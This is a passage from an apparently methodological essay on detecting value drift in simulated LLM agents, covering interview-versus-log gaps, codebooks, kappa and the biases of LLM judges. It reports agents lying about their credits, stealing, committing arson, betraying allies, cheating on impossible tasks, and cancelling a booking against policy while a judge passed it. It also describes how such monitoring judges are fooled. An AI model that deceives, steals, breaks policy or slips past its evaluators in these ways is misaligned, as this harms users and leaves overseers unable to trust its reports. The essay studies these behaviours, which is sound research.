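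Most of the "behaviour" consisted of answers to more questionnaires, so these results partly show that models describe the same character consistently. The design also favoured a strong relationship between values and behaviour, because one simulated person greatly valued power and another greatly valued tradition, and large differences in values are easier to detect in behaviour than small ones. Huang and colleagues instead measured each model's default values. A two-point shift in how much Ada cares about fairness could be real and still hardly show in her log.

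In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. One choice was between converting 10 or 20 numbers into Roman numerals, and another was between writing 10 or 20 crossword clues. Models tended to pick the shorter job more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even when the amount of text was similar. They also avoided questions whose honest answers the asker wouldn't want to hear. The estimated effect corresponds to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

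These preferences were fairly orderly. The models' rankings of question types had a median correlation of 0.79 with one another, and more capable models less often had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But Wang and colleagues didn't test characters over time or compare the choices with stated values. Their results show that models can act on consistent preferences, but don't show that interviews would uncover them, since a model that avoids unwelcome truths might still rank honesty first if asked.

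They also object that choosing an action in a hypothetical scenario has no consequences, so it is closer to another stated preference than to behaviour. This objection applies to most of the experiments above, including the Trust Game, where the dollars were imaginary. A simulated town is better in this respect, because if Ada gives away a sack of flour, she has one fewer to sell the next day.

The size of the gap also depends on the answer options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs and then resolve dilemmas between them. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick one value from each pair, its stated ranking correlated with its choices in the dilemmas at about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends", the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its clearer preferences counted. But when models could give neutral answers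 to the dilemmas too, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because few decisive choices remained. Changing the answer options between two dates could therefore create or remove a gap without any change in values.

### Why statements and actions come apart

What Ada says and what she does may differ because an interview question retrieves her sentence about a fair deal, while a request for flour retrieves last week's theft. To test this, a researcher could give a copy of Ada the same memories for both the question and the request. If the difference disappeared, the researcher would not need a hidden set of values to explain it.

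Putting a stated value in the prompt doesn't always make an agent act on it, though. Mannekote and colleagues showed models their own predictions before they played the Trust Game. The match between prediction and play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma. Mahajan and colleagues gave models their own ranking of 16 values, which often made their choices match the ranking less. Sixteen ranked values may be harder to apply than a single sentence such as Ada's.

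Agents may also fail to act on a stated value because doing so would mean giving up something else they care about. Ada loses nothing by praising fairness, but sharing flour leaves her with less to sell. She may care about fairness as much as she says but care more about staying in business, which an interviewer would miss by asking about fairness alone. It would be better to ask, "Would you give your last sack to a neighbour if it meant closing the shop tomorrow?" Her answer would still be hypothetical, but it would involve the same trade-off as the action.

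Some agents lack the skill or the opportunity to do what they value. Huang and colleagues told four models to pick the action that best expressed a given value, and the models succeeded 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell when the models instead had to play someone who held the value. The largest drop was 6.6 percentage points, for Gemini-2.5-Pro on achievement. In a simulated town, Ada may intend to help a neighbour but go to the wrong house, or she may never meet anyone in need. She may also be generous but able only to sell things, because the software has no action for giving them away.

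Finally, a value may be too general to settle a particular choice. Ada could believe that "everyone deserves a fair deal" and still sell her last sack to the first customer, give it to the hungriest or divide it. When Mahajan and colleagues gave models the option of a neutral answer, the models declined to rank one value above another in at least 48% of abstract comparisons. An agent that looks inconsistent may often be deciding for the first time how a vague principle applies.

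### Four combinations of interview and log

A researcher who has interviews and logs from two dates may find a change in the interviews, the logs, both or neither. Each result has at least one explanation that involves drift and one that doesn't. In the table, "early Ada" and "late Ada" are copies saved on day 1 and day 15.

| Interview | Log | Explanation with drift | Rival explanations | Deciding observation |
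|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Ada now puts security above fairness | A flour shortage changed both her answers and her options, or she took on the role of a shopkeeper in a crisis | Give late Ada plenty of flour and an ordinary day. Drift predicts that she still shares less than early Ada. |
| Changed | Unchanged | Her priorities changed, but no recent choice tested them | The question or the retrieved memories changed, or only her self-description did | Give both copies the same costly choice between fairness and profit. Drift predicts different choices. |
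| Unchanged | Changed | Her priorities changed, but her original persona still shapes her answers | She had less stock or different customers, or the coding changed | Give both copies the same customer, request and stock. Drift predicts that late Ada shares less. |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Both measures missed the change | Her values stayed the same | Give both copies a harder choice than any in the log. Drift predicts different choices. |

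The researcher should repeat each choice with several copies and, where possible, give early and late Ada the same memories. If late Ada shares less only when her prompt includes the theft, she may be reacting to that one event rather than applying a new priority. But removing every memory of the past fortnight would also remove the experience that could have changed her, so the researcher has to run the test both with and without those memories.

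When nothing seems to have changed, the researcher also needs to check that the measures could have detected a change. Reblitz-Richardson included a control in which the prompt ordered the model to take the wrong action, and the measured gap rose to 58%. A researcher could similarly instruct a copy of Ada to put profit first. If the copy's interview and log still looked the same as before the instruction, these measures would be poor evidence that Ada's values had held.

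### Is conduct the truer measure?

People who rely on the log can argue that conduct is what matters, because Ada's belief in fairness does not help a neighbour who has no flour. Acting also involves trade-offs that she can avoid in an interview, and actions can be less sensitive to how prompts are worded. When Huang and colleagues reworded their prompts five ways, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their average and scenario choices by 2.5%.

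But choices can be stable because of the options offered rather than the agent's values. In the same dilemmas, all ten models chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between them, and the average person's choices correlated with theirs at 0.99. Individual people differed far more, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98. The models may have agreed because some options were better advice. A kind reply to a family quarrel is usually more sensible than a domineering one, whatever the adviser values.

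An interview question elicits a certain kind of answer, and a setting elicits a certain kind of action in much the same way. Suppose the chance that Ada shares her flour is

P(share) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w − c)</sup>),

where *w* is the weight she gives to fairness and *c* is what sharing costs her. With *w* = 2 and *c* = 0.5, she shares 82% of the time. If flour becomes scarce and *c* rises to 2, the rate falls to 50%, although she cares about fairness as much as before. If the cost stays at 0.5 and *w* drops to 0.5, the rate also falls to 50%. The log alone can't tell these cases apart.

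One act can also serve several values. Ada may share flour out of kindness, to follow local custom or to win a loyal customer, and she may refuse because she is selfish or because she is saving it for someone hungrier. The same problem arose when Shen and colleagues studied an agent that rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. They counted the choice as an endorsement of power, but a manager who dislikes power might do the same to finish a project on time.

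Interviews can help with this because they at least give the researcher a stated reason to test. If Ada explains a refusal by saying she is saving flour for the hungriest, the researcher can send a hungrier neighbour to her shop. A second refusal would make her explanation less plausible. If she hands over the flour, the first refusal probably didn't mean she had stopped caring about fairness.

Ada's choices in similar shortages predict what she will do in the next one better than her opinion of herself does. To claim that her values have changed, a researcher also needs to know that she faced comparable choices on both dates and what else might have motivated them. Her conduct deserves more weight than her answers only when those conditions are met, because a fall in sharing may otherwise reflect the price of flour more than her values.

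## How is an action log coded for values?

When an agent gives a neighbour a sack of flour, the software records a tool call, a time and two names. A coder has to decide whether the agent was sharing, repaying a debt or buying a favour, and whether the haggling beforehand counts as part of the same act. Either decision can create or hide a difference between the values coded on day 1 and day 15.

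### Units and opportunities

A coder can code a log by tool call, by episode (all the actions that belong to one encounter) or by day, and the choice changes the totals. In one of the simulated towns of Emergence World, the study by Akkil and colleagues, a language model coded 29 actions as deception. They came from only about six episodes, because an agent that told five neighbours the same lie produced five entries. If Ada gave the same false excuse to two customers on day 1 and to six on day 15, the number of tool calls coded as deception would triple, although she may have decided to lie only once on each of those days.

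Coding by day causes a different error. Suppose Ada agrees to 30% of requests for flour, and the coder marks every day on which she shares at least once. She shares on 83% of days if she gets five requests a day (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>), but on only 51% if she gets two. If requests fell from five a day to two, Ada would seem to have become much less generous, even though she still agreed to 30% of them.

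Episodes are usually the best unit to code in research on values, because each tends to contain one decision. The coder needs a rule for where an episode ends, such as when the neighbour leaves the shop.

The researcher also has to count the occasions on which the agent could have acted on the value, because the number of times it does so can fall while the rate rises. If Ada takes 14 of 20 chances to share early in the run and 6 of 8 late, her rate rises from 70% to 75%. That rise is weak evidence of a change, since the standard error of the difference is about 18 percentage points.

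For Ada, an opportunity might be any episode in which a neighbour asks for flour or visibly lacks it while she has at least two sacks. This definition leaves out her response because counting only the requests she answered would exclude the neighbours she ignored. Ada could also start closing her shop whenever a hungry neighbour approached, and her rate might stay at 75% while her opportunities fell. The researcher should therefore report the number of opportunities alongside the rate and check whether the agent's own actions reduced that number.

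Akkil and colleagues calculate crime rates by dividing an agent's crimes by all of its actions, including walking, voting and writing in a diary. By that measure, an agent that started keeping a diary would look more law-abiding even if it committed as many crimes as before.

### Codebooks and coders

A codebook entry needs a definition, the cases it includes and excludes, and borderline examples. "Shares" might mean that Ada gives goods to someone who lacks them, or sells them to that person for less than half the usual price. A discount for every customer wouldn't count, and neither would a loan. Where possible, the entry should refer to things the log records, such as the price, because coders can only guess at motives.

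Researchers can write clear rules and still apply them loosely. Akkil and colleagues used a written rubric to give each of their five towns an overall label. Under the rubric, a town has collapsed when fewer than half of its agents remain before the end of the run. Three towns met that condition, but the researchers labelled only one "collapse". They labelled another of the three, in which all ten agents died, "dysfunction without governance", although the rubric describes that category's population as intact. They chose the single best fit for each town, and a second coder might well have chosen differently.

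Before coding starts, at least two coders should practise on entries that the study won't use, compare their codes, and rewrite the rules where they disagree. After that, the codebook has to stay fixed. If the coders change it halfway through, they have to recode everything so that the same rules apply to early and late entries.

The coders also shouldn't know when an entry was written. A coder who knows that a refusal came on day 15, after a robbery, may code it as selfish when they would have coded the same refusal on day 1 as prudent. The researcher can remove the dates, shuffle the early and late entries together, and hide which condition each run belonged to. The text may still reveal the date or condition, for instance if a message mentions a shortage or a dead neighbour. In Emergence World, each agent's prompt named the model it ran on, so an agent could have revealed the condition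 in conversation. To test the blinding, the researcher can ask the coders to guess whether each entry is early or late. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

### Cohen's kappa

To measure agreement, two coders independently code the same entries. The simplest result is the percentage on which they agree, but with a rare category they can reach a high percentage just by answering "no" nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

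**κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),**

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each coder gave the same number of yeses but placed them at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The table uses invented results for 100 log entries.

| Category | Both yes | Only coder A | Only coder B | Both no | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
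|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceives" (rare) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 92 | 94% | 90.5% | 0.37 |
| "Shares" (common) | 47 | 3 | 3 | 47 | 94% | 50% | 0.88 |

The coders agreed on 94 of 100 entries for "deceives", but each said yes to only 5, so the chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. They agreed on two of the eight entries that at least one of them called deceptive. If the number of deceptive entries rose from three per hundred early in the run to five late in the run, the coders' disagreement could easily account for the rise, and a reader who saw only the 94% agreement would have no reason to suspect it.

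Kappa tends to fall as a category becomes rarer, even if the coders work just as carefully, so a lower kappa for the late entries doesn't prove that the coding got worse. Publishing all four counts of the coders' agreement and disagreement for each date is safer. Kappa also can't detect an error that both coders make, such as treating every refusal as selfish.

### Five towns and their crimes

Emergence World is a good test of these rules because its widely known results are crime totals. Each of its five towns had ten agents and more than 120 tools, and ran for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini. All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions.

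Akkil and colleagues define a crime as a successful call to one of three tools, which let an agent punch another agent, steal its credits (the town's currency), or set fire to a building. Failed attempts don't count, and neither do threats, although agents also had a tool for those. The researchers also list deception and hoarding among the prohibitions, but neither has its own tool, so they don't appear in the crime totals.

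The agents' instructions about crime were inconsistent. Agents had to maintain an "Influence" score, and the prompt listed punching, hugging and flirting as ways to raise it. It then added that physical violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool called arson an extreme criminal act, to use only if the character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A punch might therefore reflect disregard for the rules, or an attempt to meet a need that the prompt had set.

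The crime totals in the table come from Akkil and colleagues' blog post announcing the study. The last column comes from a second coding in their paper, in which a language model searched all 70,489 logged actions for violence, theft, arson, deception and hoarding. The model also counted attempts and later mentions of an offence.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Violations under the wider coding |
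|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 600 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 414 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 29 |

The Claude town has the best record in the crime column, but the GPT-5-mini town has the best in the last column. All 29 of the Claude town's violations were for deception, with none on the first nine dates in the log and all on the last eight. A researcher who tracked only crimes would report no change in the Claude town, while one who used the wider codebook would report that its agents began to lie in the second week.

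Akkil and colleagues checked the 29 entries against the town's records and found that 18 were false claims of having no credits left. The other 11 came from declared experiments in which agents spread false statements to see how the population would respond. The town's laws rewarded such experiments. Whether an announced experiment counts as lying depends on how lying is defined.

The late start is probably not luck. If the six or so episodes were independent and equally likely on any of the 17 dates, the chance that all of them fell on the last eight is about 1%. But this doesn't show that the agents cared less about honesty, because nobody counted their opportunities to lie. An agent gains little by falsely claiming to be poor while everyone is well supplied.

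Even under the narrow definition of crime, the published totals differ. The blog post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The breakdown lists 28 arsons by an agent called Flora, and an appendix to the same paper lists 56. Akkil and colleagues don't explain either difference. A researcher who took an early figure from one source and a late figure from the other could mistake the discrepancy for a sharp rise or fall in crime.

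### What deaths do to a rate

Angelo compared the towns by their totals, which made Gemini's look by far the worst. But its 683 crimes took 15 days, and the 183 in the Grok town took about four. Both work out at close to 46 a day:

683 / 15 ≈ 45.5 and 183 / 4 ≈ 45.8.

This comparison depends on when the agents died. All ten Gemini agents lived to the end, so their town had 150 agent-days and 4.6 crimes per agent-day. If the Grok agents had all survived until the last hour, their town would have had 40 agent-days and the same crime rate. If they had died at a steady pace, it would have had 20 agent-days and 9.2 crimes per agent-day. The same crime total can therefore mean that the Grok agents were about as violent as the Gemini agents or twice as violent. The comparison also depends on the length of the run, since the Grok town's rate would be 37 crimes a day over five days instead of four.

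Deaths also change who is left to commit crimes. In the mixed town, the total climbed steeply until 8 April and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had developed some restraint. The blog post mentions a simpler possible explanation, the deaths of seven of the ten agents. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown, or 91%. If both were among the dead, crime would nearly have stopped without any change in the survivors. To show that the agents had developed restraint, a researcher would have to compare how often each surviving agent committed a crime when it had the chance, before and after 8 April.

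Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the general outcome was consistent, but the published figures come from one representative run per town. They say they make no causal claims about the underlying models, but this is hard to reconcile with their description of the crime indicator, which attributes a high count under identical rules to the model rather than the environment. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the Grok town with a newer Grok model and ran it three times without enforcing any rules. The number of crimes per run ranged from 0 to 33.

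### Did the Claude agents drift?

The study's best-known claim is about the two Claude agents in the mixed town. According to the blog post, Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves began to intimidate and steal when they lived among other models, which suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift".

Of the two Claude agents, Lovely committed no violations in the log, and Kade committed only three in 4,122 actions, all on day 10 and against Flora. Flora had been burning buildings since day 4, including Kade's home and the public library. Kade threatened Flora with a message that listed the fires, then stole from Flora twice. The threat doesn't meet the study's own definition of a crime, so by that definition the Claude agents committed two crimes, not three.

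Retaliation explains this sequence well. Kade acted after the fires, against the agent that had set them, and named them as the reason. The paper calls the acts retaliatory. But an agent can retaliate without any change in its values if it was always prepared to hit back at someone who burned down its home. In the all-Claude town, nobody burned anything, so Kade's clean record there doesn't show how it would have responded to provocation. To find out whether living among other models had changed Kade, a researcher would need to take a copy saved on day 1, burn its home in the same way, and see what it did.

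Kade's records in the two towns are also compatible with chance. If the three acts count as one episode in 4,122 actions, the probability that Kade would have no episode in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town is e<sup>−1826/4122</sup>, or about 64%. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the town as a whole, because the other nine agents there also committed no crimes, but none of them had lost a home to fire either.

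Survival pressure is another possible explanation. Live Science's headline, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, applies it to the whole study. Agents in Emergence World die when their energy runs out, and they can recharge only at home, using credits. A fire keeps everyone out of a building for four hours, and a single theft yields up to ten credits. Flora's arson could therefore have endangered Kade, and stealing Flora's credits would have helped. The software reported an agent's balance whenever the agent stole or recharged, so a researcher could check how short of credits Kade was. If Kade had plenty, survival would be a poor explanation.

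Imitation, which learning norms from peers would involve, has the least support. An agent that had adopted its neighbours' habits would probably have copied their most common crimes, chosen other victims too, and kept offending. Kade never punched anyone or set a fire, and committed no further violations even after Flora burned 12 buildings on day 12, two days after the thefts. An outburst confined to one day is weak evidence of a lasting change. Lovely, which ran on the same model and lived among the same neighbours, copied none of their crimes.

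The paper reports a much larger change in the opposite direction for the Grok agents, whose violations made up 4.6% of actions in the all-Grok town but only 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them, yet they also describe the Claude pair in the same ten-agent town as living among a "high-violation majority". Eight of the ten agents committed only 21 violations between them, which supports the first description. Even so, the Grok agents may just have had less reason to fight. In the all-Grok town, one agent punched another on the first day, the victim hit back at once, and the violence continued through repeated retaliation. With only three Grok agents in the mixed town, fewer victims would have hit back.

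### One log, two codebooks

Whether an action log shows drift can depend on the categories the coder uses. In the invented log below, one coder marks each entry as lawful or as a crime, defined as the agent, Ada, taking or damaging someone's property without permission. Another coder marks whether she secures or neglects the supplies she needs.

| Day | Ada's situation | What she does | Crime codebook | Survival codebook |
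|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out of bread; the bakery is open | Buys a loaf | Lawful | Secures |
| 1 | Out of firewood; a neighbour will trade | Trades candles for wood | Lawful | Secures |
| 2 | Out of water; the public well is open | Draws water | Lawful | Secures |
| 14 | Out of bread; the bakery is shut and nobody is selling | Takes a loaf through the window | Crime | Secures |
| 14 | Out of firewood; nobody will trade | Takes planks from a fence | Crime | Secures |
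| 15 | Out of water; the public well is open | Draws water | Lawful | Secures |

Under the crime codebook, Ada commits no crimes in three earlier entries and two in three later ones, so she seems to have lost her respect for property. She shows no change under the survival codebook, because she secures her supplies in every entry. Two careful coders could agree on every entry under either codebook, so checking their agreement wouldn't reveal that the conclusion depends on which codebook they use.

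The crime codebook doesn't record that Ada's lawful options had disappeared, and the survival codebook doesn't record that the baker lost a loaf. To infer anything about her values, the coder has to record what else she could have done. Ada faced the same choice on both dates only in the two entries about water, and she chose the same option each time. On days 1 and 2, she never had to choose between stealing and going without, so nobody knows whether she would have stolen then.

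The GPT-5-mini town shows how much the two framings can differ in a real log. It had two crimes, the second fewest of the five towns. But its agents failed to do what they needed to survive, and all ten died within seven days.

### When researchers set the values themselves

In Emergence World, nobody knows what the agents' values were, so nobody can check which codes track them. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the values directly, by stating in the prompt that the agents hold or reject one of Schwartz's ten values. Their simulation, CIVA, usually starts with 25 agents without personas, most often running on GPT-4o. The agents work in factories, pay a daily living cost and die if they can't afford it. They can also give resources to one another or attack one another. A successful attack removes the victim from the simulation and transfers its resources to the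 attacker. The researchers usually ran each condition three times.

GPT-5 then read the logs in three-day windows and counted seven behaviours: cooperation, betrayal, deception, misinformation, power-seeking, self-preservation and sycophancy. Some of these counts correlated strongly with the assigned values. Betrayal increased when agents were told to value power (r = 0.87) and decreased when they were told to reject it (r = −0.87), and deception followed the same pattern.

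Cooperation was more ambiguous. It increased with tradition (r = 0.93) but also with power (r = 0.67), perhaps because agents that want to dominate need allies. So if Ada cooperated more on day 15 than on day 1, a coder couldn't conclude that she had become kinder.

How an act should be coded can depend on what the agent does later. In one published log, from a community told to reject benevolence, agent 9 gave agent 12 some of its resources to strengthen their alliance. It later attacked agent 12 with the message "Sorry, it's just business." Under a codebook that counts gifts as sharing, the coder would record the first act as generous. If the two acts fall into different three-day windows, the coder never sees them together. Longer windows would help, but the coder would then have to decide how far ahead to look before coding a gift as sharing.

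In CIVA, the prompts partly create the link between values and codes. The prompt for rejecting benevolence tells agents to disregard others' well-being and focus on their own advantage, which comes close to an instruction to betray. Zhang and colleagues also checked the coding only lightly. They reviewed 30 of the coded windows by hand and found no errors, which is still compatible with errors in nearly 10% of windows, and they report no kappa. They treat the codes as descriptions of how agents interact, not as evidence of what the agents intended.

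CIVA could still help researchers test a codebook before they use it to look for drift. Its prompt repeats the assigned value every day, so that value is as strong at the end of a run as at the start. Zhang and colleagues added up the windows for each run, but a researcher could compare the early ones with the late ones. If "betrayal" became more common as food ran short, even though the prompt still told every agent to value benevolence, then the same code could also become more common in Ada's town during a flour shortage without any change in her values.

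## Do language-model coders share the biases of the agents they code?

In CIVA, the LLM judge (the model that coded the logs) was GPT-5, and most of the agents ran on GPT-4o, from the same company. A judge with similar training to the agents may accept the excuses they tend to produce, or be more lenient with text that resembles its own. These errors can create false signs of drift or hide real drift if they affect early and late log entries differently.

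### Why researchers use LLM judges

Researchers use language models as coders mainly because there is so much text to code. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, had 1,452 pieces of text, many of them several thousand words long. They estimated that people would have needed weeks to code everything twice. Two language-model judges did it for US$26.23, about two cents per piece.

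A judge's prompt usually contains the codebook, one piece of text and instructions for formatting the answer. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, used six judges to code conversations in which a user pressed a model to give up a sound position, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 is 54. The judges had to support every code with an exact quotation. Small details of the prompt mattered. In an early run, the judges avoided codes whose notes mentioned low agreement between coders, so Parikh removed the notes. The choice of judge matters too. Atif and colleagues tried two and kept the one that agreed better with people.

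The use of language models as judges grew after a 2023 comparison. Ozer and colleagues report that in this comparison GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of non-tied cases, while people agreed with one another in 81%. The comparison also included a warning that model judges were biased by a text's position and length and by whether their own model had written it.

### Position and length

A researcher might show a judge two of Ada's answers, one from each date, and ask which gives more weight to fairness. If the day 1 answer always comes first, a judge that favours the first text will report a decline in fairness even if nothing has changed.

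Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of texts in both orders and measured how far the first text's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and was 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If Ada's day 1 answers were shown first, a judge that favoured the first text by 12.5 points would find her fairer on day 1 in 62.5% of pairs, even if her answers were equally fair on both dates.

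Repeating the test wouldn't reveal position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had the largest position biases of the 21 judges, yet both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the bias, but the judge's two verdicts may conflict. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four older open-weight families changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. The researchers counted these pairs as ties, which discarded any real preference the judge had. In a study of drift, this would make a real change look smaller.

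Length bias has become much weaker. For all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. However, they tested only pairwise comparisons with one set of instructions, and length can still affect other kinds of rating. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and judges rate how wordy various models were. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and the people's at 0.44, perhaps because people don't consider every long answer wordy. If Ada's messages grew longer over the fortnight, a judge could exaggerate the change in her manner.

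### Preference for similar text

Estimates of self-preference now range from strong to none, and some models rate their own work lower than other models' work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored nearly equally. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer regardless of which answer came first, and subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

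Results on self-preference also conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge favoured its own model's answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a blind experiment in which ten judges showed no significant self-preference once the researchers controlled for quality.

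Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers separate bias from quality. If a model writes good answers, it should often prefer them when it acts as a judge. Awuni and colleagues first compared how each judge treated its own family's answers and other families' answers, and found that this "bias" correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. When they then compared how different judges treated the same answers, all four families still received extra support from their own judges, by 6.7 percentage points on average, even though no judge rated its own model's text. Yang and colleagues compared a judge's treatment of different answers, so their estimates depend on how well the two scoring models matched the pairs for quality.

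Awuni and colleagues also found that judges tended to favour text they could predict more easily, and that accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. A constant preference would cancel out when a researcher subtracts an early rate from a late one. But if Ada's messages drift towards the underlying model's default style, as the characters in *Persistent Personas?* did, a judge from the same family may find the later messages more predictable and code them more favourably. None of these experiments tested that possibility, and they measured which answers judges preferred, not how judges coded values.

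### Taking an agent's word for it

A judge can also too readily accept an agent's account of what it did. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had agents handle 2,160 simulated requests from airline and retail customers and recorded every change they made to the database. In one case, an agent cancelled a reservation against company policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

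Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on how much of the transcript it received and whether it received the policy. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether the log recorded one. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people had judged fully correct.

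The main judge also gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when run twice, but it agreed with scoring against the correct final database on only 56.2%. Im did not test whether polite wording caused the errors, and the judge could see the agents' tool calls. The simple rule is limited too, because someone must specify in advance whether a change is appropriate, and it can't show whether an expected change was the right one.

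A judge could likewise code one of Ada's refusals as concern for others because she says she is saving flour for the hungriest, even if the log shows that nobody hungrier received any.

The same bias may affect both an agent's interview and the language-model judge's codes used to check it. Contreras had 25 models describe themselves in a questionnaire, then collected ratings of their behaviour from 151 people and three language-model judges. No judge rated a model from its own company. For responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the people's. A researcher who relied on the judges would have concluded that the models described their own responsiveness fairly well.

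This is suggestive evidence that judges and models share a bias. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) without correcting for multiple tests, and it appeared clearly in only one of five traits. But if training shapes both how Ada describes herself and how a judge reads her conduct, her interview and her coded log could agree while both are wrong.

### When judges make the same mistakes

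Using several judges helps most when their errors are independent. If two judges each make errors at a rate *e*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong about an item is

**P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e).**

With *e* = 20%, this is 4% when the errors are independent and 13.6% when their correlation is 0.6. The table shows the results for a yes-or-no code.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
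|---|---|---|
| Both judges right | 64% | 73.6% |
| One judge wrong | 32% | 12.8% |
| Both judges wrong | 4% | 13.6% |
| Judges agree | 68% | 87.2% |
| Agreed codes that are wrong | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The judges with correlated errors agree on 87% of items, although each is right on only 80%. A researcher who took agreement as a measure of accuracy would trust them more than the independent pair, even though the codes they agree on are wrong far more often.

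A correlation of 0.6 is at the upper end of recent measurements. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language-model judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with an average of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Item difficulty can't explain most of the correlation, because the average fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree.

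Kohli also estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number is

**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),**

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

Judges from different companies are only slightly more independent of one another than judges from the same company. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, to check labels for online products. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and specialised decision models, and the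 judges agreed with one another more than with human labels.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, so a better model isn't necessarily a more independent judge. None of these studies coded values, which leave more room for interpretation, so the correlations could be different there.

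### Checking judges in the peer-deviance experiment

Ozer and colleagues took care to limit these problems. They put teams of three agents in a shared chat with a scripted teammate and gave each agent a coding task that it couldn't complete honestly. In some teams, the teammate admitted cheating and added that "everyone does it", while in others it stayed silent. The study tested whether the admission made agents more likely to cheat and to describe cheating as normal.

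Software detected the cheating without a judge. To code claims that cheating was normal, the researchers used two judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7. They hid the agent's model and the experimental condition from both judges, and marked any words the agent had quoted from the teammate so that the judges would ignore them. One researcher settled the 85 disagreements across the text codes, and another coded a random fifth of the items without seeing the judges' codes.

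On claims of normality, this second person agreed with the final codes 93.5% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.41 because such claims were rare. But the coding errors do not seem to have produced the main result. In the final codes, 13.7% of cheating agents called cheating normal after the teammate's admission, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. In the human-coded sample, the figures were 7 of 56 and 0 of 52. If those seven claims had been spread at random among the 108 agents, all of them would have fallen in the admission group less than 1% of the time.

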